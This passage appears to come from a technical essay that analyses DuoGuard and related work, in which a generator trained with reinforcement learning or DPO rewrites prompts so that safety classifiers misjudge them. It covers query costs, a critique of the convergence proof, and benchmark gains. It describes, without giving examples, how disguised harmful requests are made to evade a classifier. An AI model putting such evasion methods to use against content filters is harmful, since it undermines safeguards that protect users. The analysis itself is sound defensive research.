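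In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, training an attacker alone required paid calls to GPT-4.1 as both target and judge. GRPO sampled eight attacks for each objective, so each batch had 32 attacks if the batch size of 4 counts objectives. Each attack needed one reply and two scores, for a total of 96 calls per batch if each score took a separate call. The attacker was updated twice on each batch.

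PPO may make better use of a small number of queries than GRPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal batch sizes in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better with small batches because its value network made the updates less noisy. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO's lead disappeared at between 256 and 1,024 texts per update, depending on how much it relied on the value network. Once the lead had disappeared, GRPO needed less computing for comparable results.

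The value network could therefore justify the 128 GB of memory it uses if a developer pays more for queries than for GPUs. But Wei and colleagues did not test DPO, and they gave PPO's value network the correct answer and a solution to each mathematics problem. Red teaming has no equivalent of a worked solution to give the value network, so PPO's advantage might be smaller.

### Calls per update

Suppose that each update uses 64 texts, the classifier is wrong about 10% of candidates, and no candidate fails a filter.

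- PPO writes 64 candidates and makes four updates with them, so it needs 16 classifier calls per update.
- GRPO writes eight candidates for each of eight seeds and makes one update, so it needs 64 calls. With two updates per batch, it would need 32.
- DPO needs 32 pairs. Under DuoGuard's rule, 57% of seeds give a pair, so it needs about 56 seeds, or 450 candidates. One pass over the pairs takes 450 calls per update, and four passes bring this down to 112.

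The table also shows how many texts the other models process, assuming that the reference model processes each text once and developers store its log-probabilities.

| Method | Classifier calls per update | Texts the reference model reads per update | Texts the value network trains on per update | Calls per classifier error used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16 | 16 | 64 | 10 |
| GRPO | 64 | 64 | – | 10 |
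| DPO, one pass | 450 | 64 | – | 14 |
| DPO, four passes | 112 | 16 | – | 14 |

DPO needs the most calls per update, but its updates contain more of the classifier's errors. A batch of 64 candidates for PPO or GRPO includes about six errors, whereas DPO's 32 pairs include 32 errors. DPO needs only about 40% more calls per error than PPO or GRPO. It needs more because it uses only one error per seed, even when the classifier gets several of that seed's candidates wrong.

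DPO needs fewer calls per run when developers train on the same pairs several times with different settings. Spread over five runs, the original calls average about 3 per error in each run, while PPO and GRPO need 10 per error in every run.

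## Training the generator and the classifier in turn

DuoGuard trains its generator and classifier in rounds, and each learns from what the other produced in the previous round. Deng and colleagues prove that such a process can converge to an equilibrium, but the proof doesn't apply to the settings they used. Their final classifier has a higher average score than much larger classifiers, though most of its improvement came before DPO had changed the generator.

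### The loop

Deng and colleagues first train a classifier on the seeds alone. Each round then has five steps:

1. The latest generator writes eight candidates for each seed.
2. The latest classifier labels the candidates that pass the filters.
3. The candidates it gets wrong join the dataset, with the labels of their seeds.
4. A new classifier trains on the enlarged dataset.
5. The generator trains with DPO on preference pairs built from the same candidates.

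The new classifier trains from scratch, presumably starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5 model rather than random weights. Yu and colleagues also restart their classifier in every round of CHILLGuard, to prevent overfitting from repeated training. DuoGuard's dataset keeps the mistakes from earlier rounds, so a restarted classifier still trains on them.

In the published algorithm, the generator also rewrites these added texts in the next round, so a text that drifted in one round can become a mislabelled seed in the next.

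Deng and colleagues report two rounds:

| Round | Writer of the candidates | Classifier that picks out the mistakes | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Classifier 0, on seeds only |
| 1 | Untrained generator | Classifier 0 | Classifier 1, generator 1 |
| 2 | Generator 1 | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2, generator 2 |

Only the DPO run that produced generator 1 can have affected the final classifier. Generator 2 would affect the classifier only if there were a third round, and in that round a better classifier would also leave fewer seeds with a usable preference pair.

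### The minimax game

In the theory, the two models play a game whose score is the objective that PPO and DPO share, averaged over the seeds:

F = E[−log c(x̃)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

As before, c(x̃) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Training the generator raises F, and training the classifier lowers it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model could do better by changing on its own.

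Deng and colleagues use a theorem by John von Neumann to show that an equilibrium exists. The theorem requires F to be concave in the generator's probabilities and convex in the classifier's. The average reward is linear in the generator's probabilities, and subtracting the divergence makes F concave in them. Because −log c is convex in c, F is convex in the classifier's probabilities. This argument assumes that each model is a table of probabilities that can take any values, but F is generally neither concave nor convex in the weights of a neural network.

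The generator's best response to the classifier is the distribution p* derived earlier. The classifier's best response to the generator is to give each label a probability equal to the fraction of the text's occurrences that carry that label. If a text comes up 300 times from harmful seeds and 100 times from safe ones, the best classifier gives it a 75% probability of being harmful.

Finally, Deng and colleagues show that exchanging best responses can bring the models closer to a fixed point. Take two slightly different generators, and measure the difference by adding up the absolute differences in their probabilities. With S seeds, the best classifiers against them differ by at most 2/(αS) times as much. The best generators against those classifiers differ by at most 2S/(δβγ^(1/β+1)) times as much again. Multiplying the two factors removes S and gives

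k = 4 / (δ β γ^(1/β+1) α).

If k is below 1, every exchange shrinks the difference. A theorem by Stefan Banach then guarantees that the process converges to the same point from any start. With k = 0.5, ten exchanges would reduce the distance to that point to about a thousandth of its initial value or less.

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments* (2024) had already reported a proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium for a related game, in which one model writes prompts that expose another's weaknesses.

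### The condition on β

Besides β, the formula for k contains three constants:

- γ is the lowest probability that the classifier may give to either label.
- δ is a lower limit on Z, the total that normalises the best generator's probabilities. Z is the average of c^(−1/β) over the reference model's candidates.
- α is a lower limit on how often the generator writes any particular text, averaged over the seeds. It has to hold for every possible text.

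None of these can be large. The probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so γ is at most 1/2. Since c is never below γ, Z is never above γ^(−1/β), and therefore δγ^(1/β) is at most 1. If there are N possible texts, their probabilities also add up to 1, so the rarest has a probability of at most 1/N, and α can be no larger. Together, these limits give

k = 4 / (β · δγ^(1/β) · γ · α) ≥ 8N/β.

The condition k < 1 therefore requires β to be greater than 8N. If every text had exactly ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, N would be 10³⁰, and β would have to exceed 8 × 10³⁰. At that value, the best generator would barely differ from the reference model. It would raise the odds of writing a text with a c of 0.1, rather than one with a c of 0.9, by a factor of about 1 + 3 × 10⁻³¹.

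Deng and colleagues say that a large enough β ensures the condition, but they set β to 0.01 in practice. At 0.01, k is at least 800N, or 8 × 10³² in this example. The true figure would be higher, because a language model writes some texts far less often than others, which makes α much smaller than 1/N.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the process could still converge when the condition fails. The bound is also very loose, because the proof replaces the reference model's probability for each text with 1, which raises the sum of the probabilities from 1 to N.

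### A game with two texts

A small example shows how loose the condition is and what can go wrong when β is small. Suppose there is one harmful seed, one safe seed and two possible texts, A and B. The reference model writes A from the harmful seed 80% of the time and B from the safe seed 80% of the time. The classifier and the generator then take turns making their best responses.

The game is symmetrical, so we only need to track how often the generator writes A from the harmful seed. If r is the probability of A divided by the probability of B, this ratio becomes 4r^(−1/β) after the next exchange.

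| β | Start | Exchange 1 | Exchange 2 | Exchange 3 | Exchange 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 67% | 74% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 80% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

The process converges whenever β is above 1, although the proof would require a β of more than 80 when γ is 0.1. When β is 0.01, the process never converges. The classifier learns that A is a sign of harm, so the generator switches to B when it rewrites the harmful seed. The classifier then learns that B is a sign of harm, and the generator switches back to A.

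DuoGuard is unlikely to swing this sharply. Its generator makes one short pass over the pairs and probably stays far from its best response. Its classifier learns from the mistakes from all earlier rounds, so it is trained against several generators at once. Two rounds are also too few for convergence to matter much.

### What the game leaves out

The theory also has a problem that changing β cannot solve. The classifier in the game can be any function, and its best response uses the exact frequency of each label for each text, so it can be wrong only when the same text appears under both labels. If every rewrite kept its label, the best classifier would be right about all of them with equal confidence, and every candidate would get the same reward.

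In this game, the generator can gain only through label drift. At the equilibrium of the two-text example with β = 0.01, it writes A 50.3% of the time from the harmful seed and 49.7% of the time from the safe seed, so the text gives almost no information about its label.

Real classifiers make other mistakes, because they have limited training data and generalise badly to some unfamiliar texts. DuoGuard searches for these mistakes, but the theory does not include them. Even a proof that held at β = 0.01 would provide little evidence about whether DuoGuard finds them.

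The practical loop differs from the theory in several other ways:

| Theory | Practice |
|---|---|
| Each model makes its best response | The classifier makes two passes over its data and the generator makes one |
| The classifier trains on everything the generator writes | It trains on the seeds and on its predecessors' mistakes |
| Preferences follow Bradley–Terry probabilities | A misclassified candidate always beats a correctly classified one |
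| The generator's loss depends only on preferences | The settings appear to add a term for the likelihood of the preferred text |
| There are two labels | There are 12 categories of harm |
| Each language has its own game | Four languages share one classifier |
| Rounds continue until convergence | There are two rounds |

Training only on mistakes can distort the classifier's estimates of how likely texts are to be harmful. Suppose a phrase appears in 1,000 harmless candidates, 50 of which the classifier flags, and in 200 harmful candidates, 100 of which it misses. Harmful texts make up 17% of all these candidates but 67% of the mistakes. The seeds reduce the distortion because they also include texts that the classifier gets right.

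Because the classifier has 12 categories, its loss on a text can be high even when the generator gets no credit for that text. Deng and colleagues label a text unsafe if the highest of the 12 probabilities exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. If a harmful text belongs in the privacy category but the classifier gives privacy 5% and jailbreaking 90%, the loss is high. The text is still labelled unsafe, so it counts as correctly classified and the generator gets no credit.

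### Results on six benchmarks

Deng and colleagues tested their classifier on six safety benchmarks and translated four of them from English into the other languages. The table shows average F1 scores in English and German:

| Classifier | Parameters | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 8 billion | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| LlamaGuard2 | 8 billion | 59.7 | 55.4 |
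| LlamaGuard3 | 1 billion | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 43.1 | 36.8 |

DuoGuard probably averages 72.7 in French and 73.9 in Spanish. Two tables in the paper assign its averages to different languages. The detailed table gives 71.9 for German, which matches the average of its six German scores. The summary table gives 71.9 for French, 72.7 for Spanish and 73.9 for German. The detailed table lists the languages in the order English, German, French, Spanish, so someone probably copied the figures in that order without matching them to the summary table's headings. The row for the smaller LlamaGuard3 does not have this error.

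DuoGuard's lead over the larger LlamaGuard3 varies greatly between benchmarks. These are the English scores:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard | LlamaGuard3 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | +43.2 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | +16.1 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | +16.0 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | +8.0 |
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | −6.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | −8.2 |

RTP-LX accounts for 7.2 of the 11.5 points in the average lead. Without it, DuoGuard would average 71.6 and LlamaGuard3 66.4. DuoGuard's seeds also include the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test data, but their classifier was still trained on texts from the same sources, with labels assigned in the same way, so part of its lead on those two benchmarks may not come from the generator.

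The two larger classifiers trained on the same data also did well outside English. The one built on Llama-3.2 averaged 72.5 over the other three languages, and the larger one, built on Qwen2.5, averaged 74.2, compared with 72.8 for the original classifier. The smaller LlamaGuard3, also built on Llama-3.2, averaged only 44.8 in those languages. But this comparison covers the whole dataset, including the two million seeds, so it doesn't isolate the value of the new texts.

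### How much came from the generator's training

Deng and colleagues report these average F1 scores for the first round:

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 63.3 |
| Seeds and all generated texts | 64.1 |
| Seeds and the selected mistakes | 70.8 |

The untrained generator wrote all the new texts in this comparison, so DPO did not contribute to the gain of 7.5 points. The gain came from the generator's instructions, the filters and the classifier's choice of texts. Training on everything, which is closer to the theory, improved the result by only 0.8 points.

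The comparison removed the selection of mistakes and apparently the quality filters too, so it does not show which mattered more. The mix of languages also changed, from 81% English in the seeds to 13% English, 35% German, 27% French and 24% Spanish in the new texts. Real data in another language can help a great deal by itself. When Deng and colleagues added French seeds to English ones, the F1 score on the French version of the OpenAI benchmark rose from 51.3 to 65.2. But the full set of generated texts presumably also contained plenty of German, French and Spanish and brought almost no gain, so the mix of languages is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

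The second round is the only one in which DPO could have helped. Deng and colleagues do not say whether the first-round averages cover English or all four languages. If they cover all four, the final average is 73.4, and the second round added about 2.6 of the 10.1 points gained overall. If they cover only English, the second round added 4.1 of the 11.6 points gained.

Even this smaller gain may not come from DPO, because in the second round the classifier also received more training data and a better classifier picked out the mistakes. Another set of candidates from an untrained generator might have produced much of the same improvement, but Deng and colleagues report no such run. They also report no error bars, so a difference of two or three points could be partly chance.

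Deng and colleagues recently published the seeds and the first round's data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. These data do not help to settle the question, because the DPO-trained generator wrote none of the texts.

### Later tests of the same idea

CHILLGuard comes closest to isolating the effect of DPO. In its second round, Yu and colleagues discard the untrained generator's rewrites and replace them with rewrites from the trained one. The seeds and the number of rewrites per seed stay the same, so the amount of data hardly changes. They measured F1 on their own Chinese test set for three sizes of classifier:

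| Classifier's parameters | Seeds only | With the untrained generator | With standard DPO | With modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.8 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.7 |
| 4 billion | 79.9 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| 8 billion | 78.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

At every classifier size, the untrained generator raised the score more than either kind of DPO did afterwards. It added 8.3 points on average. Standard DPO added another 0.9, an average lowered by a drop for the smallest classifier, while DPO with an adjustable β added another 4.9.

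Rewritten prompts make up 62% of the test set. Yu and colleagues produced them with other models and instructions, but for a similar purpose, to disguise harmful requests and vary harmless ones. Training on rewrites may therefore help more on this test than on ordinary user messages.

Yu and colleagues also had a separate language model score the texts for faithfulness to the original meaning, difficulty of detection and naturalness. The original prompts scored 5.53 on average. Rewrites from the generators trained with standard DPO scored between 5.69 and 6.24, and those from the modified version between 6.18 and 6.30. This ranking matches the classifiers' results. But there is no score for the untrained generator's rewrites, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from DPO and how much from asking a model to rewrite the prompts.

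Evidence from other training algorithms and targets is also mixed. When Ilin and colleagues trained a generator with GRPO against a small classifier, the classifier did not improve on the one benchmark they reported. In AdvGame, where the target was a chatbot, Paulus and colleagues found that keeping the attacker fixed made the defender somewhat less safe, though it made almost no difference on one of the three sets of attacks.

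A direct test of DPO's effect in DuoGuard would be to repeat the second round with the untrained generator. Classifier 1 would pick out the mistakes as before, and a new classifier would train on the same number of them, in the same mix of languages. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference between the new classifier and the original classifier 2 would come from DPO. At the speeds Deng and colleagues report, the test would take about 58 hours.
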